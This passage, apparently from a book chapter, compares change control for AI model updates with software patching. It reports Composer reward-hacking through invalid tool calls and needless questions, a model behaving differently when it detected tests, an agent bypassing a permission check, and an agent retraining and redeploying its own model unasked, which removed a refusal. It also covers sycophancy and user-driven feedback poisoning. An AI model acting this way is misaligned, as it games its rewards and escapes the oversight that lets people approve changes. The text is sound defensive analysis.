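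They also need to be able to see how the new version differs from the old one, because an impact analysis starts from what changed. In CrowdStrike's file, the important difference was that one field no longer contained a wildcard. A reviewer who knew that the code supplied only 20 values could have predicted the crash. Ginter's refinery engineers can't see what changed in a Windows update, so they have to rely on Microsoft's analysis and their own tests.

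Tests have to be repeatable. If the old version passes a test every time and the new version fails it, engineers can suspect the change. Comparing versions is harder when a fault depends on timing, as the Ivenix pump's over-infusion fault did. A tester who doesn't control the timing might run the same test a hundred times on each version and see a failure only on the old one, even though both have the fault.

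Finally, staff must be able to reverse the change. They need a copy of the old version, and it must still be able to read the system's data. If a patch converts the drug library to a new format, reinstalling the old software may not be enough. The machine also has to work well enough to receive the correction. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file after 78 minutes, but many computers crashed before they could download the replacement, and staff had to repair them by hand. By July 29, ten days after the outage, about 99% of the sensors were back online. Rollback also can't undo harm already done, such as a wrong dose a pump gave while running the new version.

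## How updating a trained model differs from patching code

Change control for ordinary software relies on engineers being able to identify a flaw, see what a patch changes, repeat their tests and restore the old version. Some parts of an AI system meet these conditions about as well as other software does. The model's weights meet them poorly, except that a developer can easily keep a copy of the old weights.

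### The parts of an AI system

*Context Scaling* (Qiu, 2026) separates a model's weights from its context, which is everything the model receives when it produces an answer. The context includes the user's request and can also include the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), documents that a search program retrieves, notes from earlier conversations, and results from tools such as a calculator or a patient database. Developers usually add filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

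Suppose again that a model on a hospital's management server suggests infusion rates. People could control a change to each part of that system to a different degree:

| Part | Can people read the change? | Can they confine it? | Can they test it? | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only as numbers | Not reliably | Only on a sample of requests | Yes, by reloading the old weights |
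| Standing instructions | Yes | No, the model receives them with every request | Only on a sample of requests | Yes, quickly |
| Filters | Yes for written rules, no for trained filters | Yes, a filter can only pass or block | Yes, on saved requests | Yes, quickly |
| Retrieved documents | Yes | Mostly, to requests that retrieve them | Partly, because new requests retrieve new combinations | Yes, if the hospital controls the documents |
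| Stored memory | Yes, if the system stores it as text | Yes, if each user's memory is separate | Poorly, because every user's memory differs | Only if someone kept an earlier copy |
| Tools | Yes, if the hospital has the code | Yes, by limiting what each tool may do | Yes, with dummy patients | The tool, yes, but often not what it did |

Standing instructions are the easiest part to read, but their effects are hard to predict. If the hospital tells the model to keep its answers short, the model may start leaving out warnings.

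A retrieved document can also act as an instruction. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a since-repaired flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a specially written email trigger the disclosure of sensitive data without the user doing anything. An operator who checked documents less carefully because they seem to be only data would be repeating CrowdStrike's mistake with its content files.

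Adding a tool can make a model much more capable without changing its weights. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper on AI governance, gives the example of Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which combined a language model with tools such as a code browser and a debugger. It was the first agent of its kind to discover a previously unknown security flaw. An operator who adds a tool therefore needs an impact analysis even if the weights stay the same.

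### Weights and the four conditions

The Copilot flaw has an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, like a flaw in any other program. Faults in a model's weights are harder to identify. Suppose nurses report that the infusion model suggests rates too high for small children. The developer can collect examples, but there is no faulty line of code to find. Nobody knows at what body weight the fault begins, which drugs it affects or whether it depends on how the nurse words the request. After retraining the model, the developer can check that it now handles the collected examples correctly, but this doesn't show that the fault is gone.

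Understanding what changed is no easier. The developer can subtract the old weights from the new ones, but the result is a list of millions or billions of numbers. No reviewer can predict from it which doses will change, so developers have to do most of their impact analysis by experiment. They may be able to do some of it before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity on a set of test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, could predict how well it would behave on those questions afterwards, though this would help only with questions somebody had thought to include.

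Tests of a fixed set of weights can be repeatable. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, but developers can make them pick the most probable word each time. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, ran several versions of Google's Gemini Flash this way, three times each. The share of correct answers varied by less than 0.1 percentage points between runs. Choosing the tests is harder, because a model may behave well on one wording of a request and badly on another.

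Weights meet the last condition best, because the developer can reload the old file. Doing so also restores the old flaw, as any rollback would. Further training to remove an unwanted effect, however, is another change and may have side effects of its own.

### Refusals lost through harmless training

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but later training can weaken those refusals. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on only 10 harmful examples, for less than $0.20, and the model then followed nearly any harmful instruction. They also found that fine-tuning on ordinary datasets with no harmful purpose weakened refusals, though less severely. A customer who only wanted a better chatbot could therefore make it less safe without noticing.

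Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested this second effect on a larger scale in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They fine-tuned eight chat models on five harmless datasets, producing 138 new versions, and gave each version 288 harmful requests. In 84 of the 138 versions, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points.

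The effect of fine-tuning depended on both the data and the model. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 0.7% of the harmful requests before fine-tuning. After a short run on general instructions or coding tasks, it complied with between 34% and 59%. After the same amount of training on school maths problems or medical exam questions, the rate was no more than 1.4%. But the maths problems raised another model's compliance by 23 to 35 points, so a developer can't assume that maths is safe training data.

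Chance also affected the results. Cao and colleagues repeated each short run three times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random parts of training. The three results typically differed by about 5 points, but in one case they differed by 26. For four of the 40 combinations of model and dataset, training weakened refusals by 10 points or more with some seeds but not with others. Evidence about one set of weights therefore doesn't automatically apply to another set produced from the same data by the same method. A developer who loses the tested file and repeats the training can't assume that the original safety evidence applies to the new file.

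Other details of the training may also matter. Cao and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B retained its refusals after fine-tuning on these maths problems, but *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same problems substantially weakened the model's safety. The paper also proposes a training method that preserved much more of that safety, so developers may be able to reduce this side effect without giving up fine-tuning.

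Cao and colleagues also built a simple detector that read a model's internal state and separated harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the detector still worked almost perfectly in all of them. Just before the answer began, it missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the versions with weakened refusals. The models still carried the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on the answer. This reading is partly an inference, because the detector shows what information is present, not what the model uses. A repair might therefore need only to restore the refusals, without teaching the model again what is harmful, but a developer couldn't tell this from the refusal rate alone.

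### Broad misbehaviour after narrow training

In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code, it began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as suggesting violence as a way to make money quickly. Researchers call this broad misbehaviour *emergent misalignment*. According to Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the model misbehaved in 20% of its answers to eight selected questions and 6% of its answers to a set of 48 chosen in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training examples presented the same code as material for a security course.

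*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison so far, found that models differ enormously in how much narrow fine-tuning worsens their behaviour on other subjects. The researchers fine-tuned eight models on each of 13 narrow datasets, then tested for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination. They removed test questions on the same subject as the training data. Their score is the increase in bad behaviour divided by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaved in 10% of answers before training and 55% after would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 45 points out of a possible 90.

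Ministral-3-14B averaged 0.565 and Qwen3.8-27B only 0.001. Ministral's score may partly reflect a general loss of ability, since it also did worse on ordinary tests. Qwen's may reflect the training method, which left much of its unusual design untouched. Model size did not explain the differences. When Domingues and colleagues trained the models on the same questions with good answers, the scores stayed near zero, so the bad answers probably raised the scores. But they ran each combination only once, and the refusal experiments suggest that a second run could have given different results.

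The same study shows how easily a test can miss a side effect. After training on insecure code, the eight models gave no misaligned answers, on average, to the eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected, but the models' discrimination score rose by 0.18. A developer who used only those eight questions as a regression test would have approved the update.

Researchers still disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. One explanation is that the model already represents different kinds of speaker, and training on bad advice makes it behave more like a reckless one. Nadaf tested this on a single model, Qwen2.5-14B, by giving it identical answers after descriptions of a reckless speaker and a careful one, and recording how its internal state differed. The differences were similar across four unrelated subjects. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers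 from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random differences of the same kind had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers without any fine-tuning.

This is good evidence for the explanation in that model, but it isn't yet a way to confine an update, because the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on. When Nadaf instead tried to remove the problem by editing the weights after training, the misbehaviour could still return.

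Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical in *An Emergent Mirage*. They trained the same model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. They reproduced the broad misbehaviour, and at first about 40 safe examples seemed to remove it. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, this quick effect largely disappeared. A developer who saw only the first result might have believed that a small corrective update was enough.

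A corrective update can also hide the problem. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 22.3% of the time when it was told to format its answers as Python code. In another experiment, they trained models on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models could also pass the usual tests and still misbehave when something in the request resembled the insecure code.

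Dubiński and colleagues accept that such corrections may still be worthwhile, because they often reduce misbehaviour even on requests that resemble the bad data. But anyone testing a correction needs to include such requests, and a hospital that buys a model usually won't know what the bad data contained.

### Better on average, worse for some patients

Even an update that does what the developer wanted can break individual cases. Suppose the developer of the infusion model tests the old and new versions on the same ten patients:

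| Patients | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Right | Right |
| 6 and 7 | Right | Wrong |
| 8 to 10 | Wrong | Right |

Suppose an update to a model repairs three of ten test cases and breaks two others. Accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, but that change doesn't show the two new failures. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call the broken cases negative flips and measure them as a share of the cases the old version got right, which here is two in seven, or 29%.

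A rule that required only that the new version be at least as good overall would accept this update. The hospital might reject it if patients 6 and 7 are small children and the nurses have learned to trust the model's suggestions for children. To find such cases, the developer has to keep the old version's answers and compare them one by one with the new version's. The same comparison can measure leakage, the share of decisions outside an update's declared scope that the update changes.

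In an example from Sheng and Lu, Qwen2.5 correctly chose the blue whale when asked for the loudest animal on Earth. Qwen3 chose the howler monkey, even though it was about 4 percentage points more accurate in their tests.

Yu and colleagues tested AI models that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query, counting a grade as correct if it matched a human's. Moving from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to version 3.5 raised accuracy from 46.8% to 54.1% on one set of passages and from 58.8% to 62.0% on another, but 5.7% of the grades went from right to wrong.

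The move from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini was much worse, with a reported loss of 28.0%. Yu and colleagues describe this as a share of the grades that the older model had got right, but their accuracy figures fit only if it is a share of all grades. On that reading, the newer model wrongly graded about half of what the older one had got right. The same update raised accuracy when the instructions instead had the models grade each passage against a list of questions. An operator who tests the new weights with one set of instructions therefore learns little about how they will work with another.

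Going back to the old version also causes new errors. The update from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 broke 6.7% of the grades, but reversing it would break 21.8%, because the update had also fixed many.

A developer could instead keep both versions and send each request to the one more likely to be right. Sheng and Lu tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests to the old model. Of the three cases they describe in detail, only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 percentage points. In the other two, the old model's mistakes roughly matched or outweighed its successes. They also chose the warning signs for risky requests after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose them beforehand would probably do worse.

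### OpenAI's withdrawn update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

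OpenAI had combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial when tested separately. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's review included several controls that a security engineer would expect: automated tests, trials by experts, and a release to a small number of users before everyone else. But none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The small release didn't make up for this because it mainly measured whether users liked the model, and users may well like a model that flatters them. These users gave the update good ratings, so engineers had no obvious sign of a fault like the crashes they might see when testing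 a software patch this way.

Some expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these few subjective doubts against good test results and released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". One control, a regression test for sycophancy, was missing, and managers overruled another, the experts' judgement.

OpenAI monitored the new version over the weekend and by Sunday had decided it had to act. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. It succeeded, but it couldn't undo anything people had already done on the model's advice.

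Afterwards, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, to let behaviour problems block a release even when the measurements look good, and to consider a trial phase with volunteers. It had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it in advance, but it now concluded that there is no such thing as a small launch. In change control, a developer therefore shouldn't treat an update to the weights as routine just because the intended change is small.

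### The unauthorised change to Grok

The following month, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in its replies on the social network X. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had changed Grok's standing instructions at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and, according to the company, violated its policies.

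This change was much easier to review than OpenAI's, because anyone who read the new instruction could probably have predicted its effect. xAI had a procedure for reviewing changes to the instructions, but whoever made this one bypassed it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

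xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions so that the public could comment on every change, to add checks so that employees couldn't change them without a review, and to set up a team to watch for problems around the clock. The second measure deals most directly with the cause. Publication lets outsiders notice a bad instruction, but probably only after it has taken effect. If the servers accepted new instructions only with a second person's digital signature, one employee couldn't have released the change alone.

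### Patching the parts around the model

Developers don't have to change the weights every time something goes wrong. They can edit the standing instructions, as OpenAI did that Sunday night, or add a filter, which is also quick. If someone finds a phrase that makes the infusion model suggest dangerous rates, the developer can collect examples of the attack, generate variations and train a filter to recognise them, without changing the model. This is much like Braband and Schäbe's onion-skin design, with the weights as the core.

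A trained filter has weights too, and retraining it can have side effects. But the filter can only pass or block a request, so a bad update can only let attacks through or block ordinary requests. The developer can measure both errors on saved requests before releasing the update.

A filter can wrongly refuse many more requests than the number of attacks it stops, because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are attacks. A filter that stops 95% of attacks and wrongly blocks 0.1% of ordinary requests would stop 95 attacks and refuse about 1,000 ordinary requests. If retraining on a new attack raised those rates to 99% and 0.2%, the filter would stop four more attacks a day and refuse about 1,000 more ordinary requests. That might be worthwhile if each attack could kill someone, but not if the attacks only produce rude jokes.

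At ChatGPT's scale, even a small error rate affects many people. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported 500 million weekly users. If each made only one ordinary request a week, a filter that wrongly blocked 0.1% of them would refuse half a million requests each week. Some of those refusals could do harm, for example if a nurse needed an urgent answer about an overdose.

A developer can at least check quickly how often the filter wrongly refuses ordinary requests. If it handles about 3,000 of them without a wrong refusal, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, by the same calculation as for the pump's cut-off. A computer can rerun 3,000 saved requests for every new version of the filter. The result holds only if the saved requests resemble future ones, so the developer has to keep adding new ones, including harmless requests that look like the latest attack.

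Filters work best against attacks with a recognisable pattern. They would have done little about GPT-4o's sycophancy, because the users weren't attacking anything and many of the answers would have looked harmless one at a time. A filter also leaves the flaw in the weights, so an attacker who finds a new wording can exploit it again. The developer can keep retraining the filter while preparing and testing new weights.

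## AI systems that learn while in use

A filter lets a developer respond to a new attack without changing the model's weights. Some developers instead keep training a model on what its users do. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) defines continual learning as the ongoing updating of a model on new observations, without retraining from scratch. The model usually has to retain what it learned before.

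Suppose a nurse corrects the infusion model's suggested rate for a small child. The system can save the correction as a note (memory) or look up the rate in the hospital's dosing guide (retrieval). Both leave the weights unchanged, and staff can delete a bad note or an outdated guide. With scheduled retraining, the developer might collect a year of corrections, then train, test and release a new version. With continual learning, the correction changes the weights of the model in use. Nobody has a reliable way to remove only that correction afterwards, and reloading older weights would also discard everything else the model had learned since.

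These categories can overlap. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that bypasses a permission check and saves the method as a reusable skill. At that point, only the agent's memory has changed. If a developer later trains a model on the agent's work, the method can enter the model's weights, and deleting the saved skill no longer removes it.

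### How new learning erases old

A neural network's skills share weights, so training it on a new task can damage its performance on an old one. Researchers call this *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), training a Qwen3 model on medical exam questions cut its accuracy on school maths problems by 32.5 percentage points. When the researchers selected training examples by how strongly each would change the weights, accuracy fell by only 2.5 points.

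Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests, which is another case of forgetting. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) treats safety training as the model's first task and a customer's fine-tuning as its second. Ordinary fine-tuning does nothing to preserve what the model learned in the first.

With continual learning, a model's safeguards can weaken repeatedly. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two chat models on three harmless tasks in turn: writing code, summarising German text and answering science questions. Across the six possible orders, both models ended up complying with more harmful requests than before, and much of the variation was associated with which task came last. A developer can choose the order of planned training runs but not the order in which a model learns tasks from its users.

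Developers can limit forgetting by *replay*, which mixes old examples into the new training data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to each task's 5,000 and compared two ways of using them. Training the Mistral model to copy the correct responses cut its compliance with harmful requests to an average of 51 points below the original rate, but raised its refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones by 53 points. Training it to match the original model's outputs on the same examples lowered harmful compliance by only 5 points and raised needless refusals by about the same amount. Matching the original model preserves the behavior that was approved, including its faults. The experiment covered only three rounds of training, so it doesn't show whether either method would keep working over hundreds.

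### A new version every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has applied continual learning to a product in wide use. It trains its programming model, Composer, by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes simulated sessions that imitate real ones as closely as possible. But a computer is easier to simulate than the person using it, so Cursor also trains on real sessions. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a cycle that takes about five hours:

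1. People use the current version, and Cursor records how they respond to its work.
2. Cursor's software turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from these sessions into rewards and penalties.
3. The training program calculates how to adjust all the weights and produces a new version.
4. Cursor runs the new version through automated tests, including a set called CursorBench, to check for significant regressions.
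5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version and collects responses to it.

The weights stay fixed between releases, so Cursor has a baseline, but it may last only five hours. The short cycle also helps training, which works best on responses to the version it is adjusting. Training on older data is more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

The fourth step is a regression gate, a set of tests that a version must pass before release. Jackson and colleagues don't specify how large a drop in score would stop a release. The gate must also fit into a five-hour cycle, so experts don't have time to use each version for a week and report that something feels off, as some of OpenAI's testers did before the sycophantic update.

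GitHub's *Evolving GitHub Copilot’s next edit suggestions through custom model training* describes a slower process for a similar product. GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month and tests them automatically. Engineers at GitHub and Microsoft then use them in their daily work, and the most promising models handle a small percentage of real requests.

In trials that compared versions on real users, Cursor's method made Composer 1.5's edits 2.28% more likely to stay in the code. It also cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and delays by 10.3%. These gains matter to programmers, but they are little evidence of safety, because insecure code can stay in a project for years without anyone complaining.

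Composer also learned two ways to get better rewards without doing better work, which researchers call *reward hacking*. One involved the calls Composer makes to tools, for example to read a file. Cursor at first discarded any session with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

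Composer's other trick was to ask the user a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit. Asking is sometimes right, but the reward never penalised Composer for code it hadn't written, so it edited less and less. Jackson and colleagues noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

An earlier Cursor product shows why such a small detail matters. Tab predicts a programmer's next change and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

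0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing nothing when *p* is below 25%, as its developers intended. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, they accepted roughly as many suggestions as before and rejected far fewer. The same arithmetic explains Composer's questions. If a risky edit has a negative expected reward and asking a question carries no penalty, the model does best by asking, whether or not the user needs to be asked.

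Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also harder for a model to get away with, because people trying to finish their work notice when it cheats. That is plausible for broken code, but relying on users to notice wouldn't have helped with GPT-4o's sycophancy, since they gave the flattering version good ratings.

In a later interview, Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano said that the company was trying to shorten the cycle but would eventually have to lengthen it, because the model was taking on longer tasks. He also said that live learning can't build a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad model and so it gets no feedback. For its next model, Composer 2.5, Cursor credited larger-scale training, more complex training environments and new learning methods.

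### Do evaluations expire?

An evaluator's report on a frozen model describes the weights that people use until the next release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that this is no longer true when a model learns continually. Its example is CodeBot, an imaginary coding assistant that passes its safety evaluation and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it gets better at exploiting them. Professionals with good reasons for their requests object when it refuses, so it refuses less often. It might also learn to behave more cautiously when a conversation looks like a test. CodeBot becomes less safe without any attack, and the evaluators' report no longer describes it.

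Cassano's interview gives some support to the worry about tests, since Composer could sometimes detect that it was in a simulated environment and then behaved differently than in real use. A report could also go out of date quickly. If outside evaluators needed a week to test one version, Cursor could have released about 33 newer ones by the time they finished.

Continual testing is not enough on its own, because the model might learn from the tests how to pass them. The Initiative suggests several other measures, including logs of what the model learned and a limit on how far it may move from its evaluated state. It also hopes researchers will be able to check directly whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals have survived an update.

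Experiments give reasons for caution about that last idea. In the study by Cao and colleagues, models' refusals weakened even though the models still carried the information that a request was harmful. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado compared how far training methods moved a pattern of internal activity associated with refusing. The method that moved it further from the original left the model complying with fewer harmful requests. In the Llama model trained this way, refusals largely persisted even when the researchers removed the pattern. Whether an internal signal has changed therefore does not always show whether a model will behave safely.

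In *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) reject the assumption that a fixed model is the safer choice. The world changes, both on its own and sometimes because of what the model does. People's goals change too, and situations arise that training never covered. A fixed model then either gets worse or needs people to retrain it, and both carry risks. One of their examples is the ride-hailing company Lyft, which in 2021 introduced a system that learned from each match between driver and rider. Each match moved a driver, which changed the options for the next one. Lyft reported over $30 million in extra revenue a year, after extensive trials that alternated between the new system and the old.

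The researchers also tested the argument on a simulated pendulum, which a program had to swing upright and balance. One program kept learning throughout. They saved copies of it every 30,000 steps and ran them without further learning. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the program that kept learning. When the joint gradually rusted, the copies no longer pushed hard enough and their performance fell, while the learning program kept up.

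The experiment shows that a fixed program can fail because its surroundings change, but the researchers built that change into the test and never retrained the frozen copies. The experiment therefore compares continual learning with no updates at all, whereas most developers of fixed models release new versions from time to time.

*Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) offers a more realistic test, using five years of maintenance records from Bosch factories. Over that period, the company introduced new product configurations, bringing the total to 25. Models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting those still in production, and Bosch could not keep all the old sensor data for retraining. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with alternatives such as ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.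 This is good evidence that protecting against forgetting is worthwhile, but weaker evidence about freezing a model, since several of the alternatives also learned from new data.

The Initiative is right that an evaluation of old weights can't be relied on for new ones, but an evaluation can also go out of date while the weights stay fixed, as Behdin and colleagues point out. A model that learns in use faces both problems, because its weights and its surroundings both change, though it can also adapt sooner. Learning in use therefore suits code suggestions, where mistakes are usually minor and the programmer responds within seconds. With drug doses, harm may appear days later, and a nurse's acceptance of a suggested rate doesn't show that the rate was right. Behdin and colleagues limit their argument to systems that receive a trustworthy measure of success after release, which the infusion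 model may not have.

### When safety wants updates and security wants them stopped

Safety engineers tend to resist changes to ordinary software while security engineers tend to demand them, but these positions can reverse when a model learns from its users.

If the hospital opens a ward for premature babies, the infusion model may suggest wrong rates more often, even though nobody has changed it. A safety engineer would then want the model updated soon. A security engineer might want to switch the learning off, because anyone who can write notes or rate the model's suggestions can influence the next version. An attacker has to break into the maker's systems or deceive its staff to tamper with an ordinary patch, whereas with live learning every user contributes to the update by design. The hospital's signature check wouldn't catch a poisoned update, because the maker would sign it like any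 other.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat et al., 2025) showed that one user without special access can change a model for everyone by sending it prompts and rating its answers. After training on such ratings, small models with about 7 billion weights repeated invented facts and false financial news, and wrote insecure code. To find out how strong the effect could be, the researchers also put false examples directly into the training data. The model then chose the false answer in 97% of multiple-choice questions, while its score on a test of general knowledge fell only from 63.2% to 62.9%. A regression gate of general tests would probably have passed that update.

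In those experiments, 200 of the 2,000 training examples were poisoned, a far larger share than one user could supply to a popular product. But Hillel and colleagues cite evidence that the number of malicious examples matters more than their share, so having many users may protect a company less than it seems to. However, they ran their own experiments in a laboratory, without the filters a company might apply to its users' feedback. A company could also limit how much any one account contributes, though an attacker might then open more accounts.

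Reversing a poisoned update is harder when updates are frequent. If Cursor discovered an attack a month after it began, there could be 144 newer versions, each trained from the one before. Going back to the last clean version would remove the poison but also a month of legitimate corrections. Cursor would also need records good enough to identify that version.

The hospital could meet both engineers' concerns by collecting corrections continuously but training on them only after someone has checked them. For the new ward, it could have a nurse or doctor calculate each rate until a tested version is ready. Updates would be slower than with live learning, but unchecked notes and ratings would stay out of the weights.

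### The risk over 1,752 updates

A release every five hours adds up to 1,752 a year. Suppose the tests are very good, and the chance that any one update brings in a harmful change that they miss is only 0.1%. If the updates are independent, the chance of at least one such change in a year is

1 − 0.999<sup>1,752</sup> ≈ 83%

| Chance per update | Chance of at least one harmful change in a year |
|---|---|
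| 1% | Over 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 83% |
| 0.01% | 16% |
| 0.001% | 1.7% |

A developer who released four versions a year would face the same 83% risk only if each had about a 35% chance of introducing a harmful change. Rare releases aren't necessarily safer, because a quarterly release may combine as much change as 438 small ones, and its chance of doing harm could be much higher than 0.1%. But the developer has weeks to test it.

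The updates are unlikely to be independent, because they all pass through the same tests. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the tests have a serious blind spot, in which case each update has a 1% chance of introducing a harmful change. Otherwise, no harmful change gets through. The average chance per update is still 0.1%, but the chance of at least one harmful change in a year falls from 83% to about 10%. The expected number is still about 1.75 a year, because a developer whose tests have the blind spot should expect 17 or 18. Good results in the first few months would be some evidence that the tests have no such blind spot.

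The chance may also rise over time. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) describes a way to measure the pressures that make particular traits more common during reinforcement learning. If the reward stays the same, many of those pressures will probably persist from one update to the next. Composer's habit of asking questions grew under this kind of persistent pressure. Gong and colleagues add that a developer who revises the tests using outputs that earlier tests approved may reinforce the earlier tests' blind spots.

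Harm can build up even if no single update is harmful. For example, a gate might reject a new version if it complies with harmful requests at least 1 percentage point more often than the previous version. If each update adds 0.01 points, every update passes, and after a year of 1,750 updates the rate has risen by 17.5 points. Comparing each version with a fixed baseline would catch this at the hundredth update, after about three weeks, if the tests could measure the rate that precisely, which is itself a statistical problem.

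How long each harmful change stays in use also matters. With 1.75 harmful changes a year, a developer who removed each one within a day would have a harmful version in use for less than two days a year. If each lasted a month, the total would be around 50 days. Frequent releases can shorten that time, because a correction doesn't have to wait for the next quarterly release, but only if somebody notices the problem.

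### Agents that retrain themselves

In the examples so far, a developer decided that the model should learn. In September 2026 the AI security company Irregular described a coding agent that made this decision itself, in *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*. In the experiments, the same model powered both the agent and an application that the agent maintained. The application translated plain-language requests into an invented query language, and at first it got every test query wrong. The researchers told the agent that users were receiving incorrect outputs and asked it to make the system handle their queries correctly.

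The agent traced the errors to the shared model, fine-tuned it and deployed the new version. This changed the application and every future copy of the agent, although nobody had told it to train or replace anything. Agents were more likely to propose retraining the model when they had access to training tools and the weights, and less likely when there was a clear fix in the application's own code. Capable models sometimes proposed retraining even when the task included no hint of it, but they completed the whole process less reliably.

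Such a repair can fix the intended problem and still cause others. In Irregular's experiments, the agent's retraining removed a refusal that the model had learned. A retrained model could also absorb sensitive information and reproduce it later without access to the source.

Ordinary change control can miss this kind of update. An engineer may have good reasons to let an agent both run training jobs and deploy software, but with both permissions, the agent can replace the model without anyone approving the new one. Irregular recommends deciding in advance whether an agent may modify the model at all, and requiring evaluation and approval of any version it produces. The approval has to come from outside the agent's control, because an agent that can edit the tests or sign the release can approve its own replacement.

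## Changes approved before they are made

An outside reviewer, such as a regulator or a hospital, can approve each new version of a model that changes twice a year, but can hardly keep up with one that changes every five hours, as Cursor's does. The reviewer can instead approve a range of changes in advance, along with the method for making and testing them. The developer may then release any version that stays within the range and passes the tests.

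Security teams do something similar when a change board approves a plan for monthly laptop patches and leaves staff to install each one. The board doesn't know what next month's patches will contain, but it accepts this because most carry little risk and staff can usually remove a bad one. In US medical device law, this idea takes the form of a *predetermined change control plan*, which covers more serious changes. Each of these would normally need its own FDA review, so the maker has to specify the changes and their tests before training the new version, and the plan can't cover changes the maker didn't expect.

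### The three parts of a US plan

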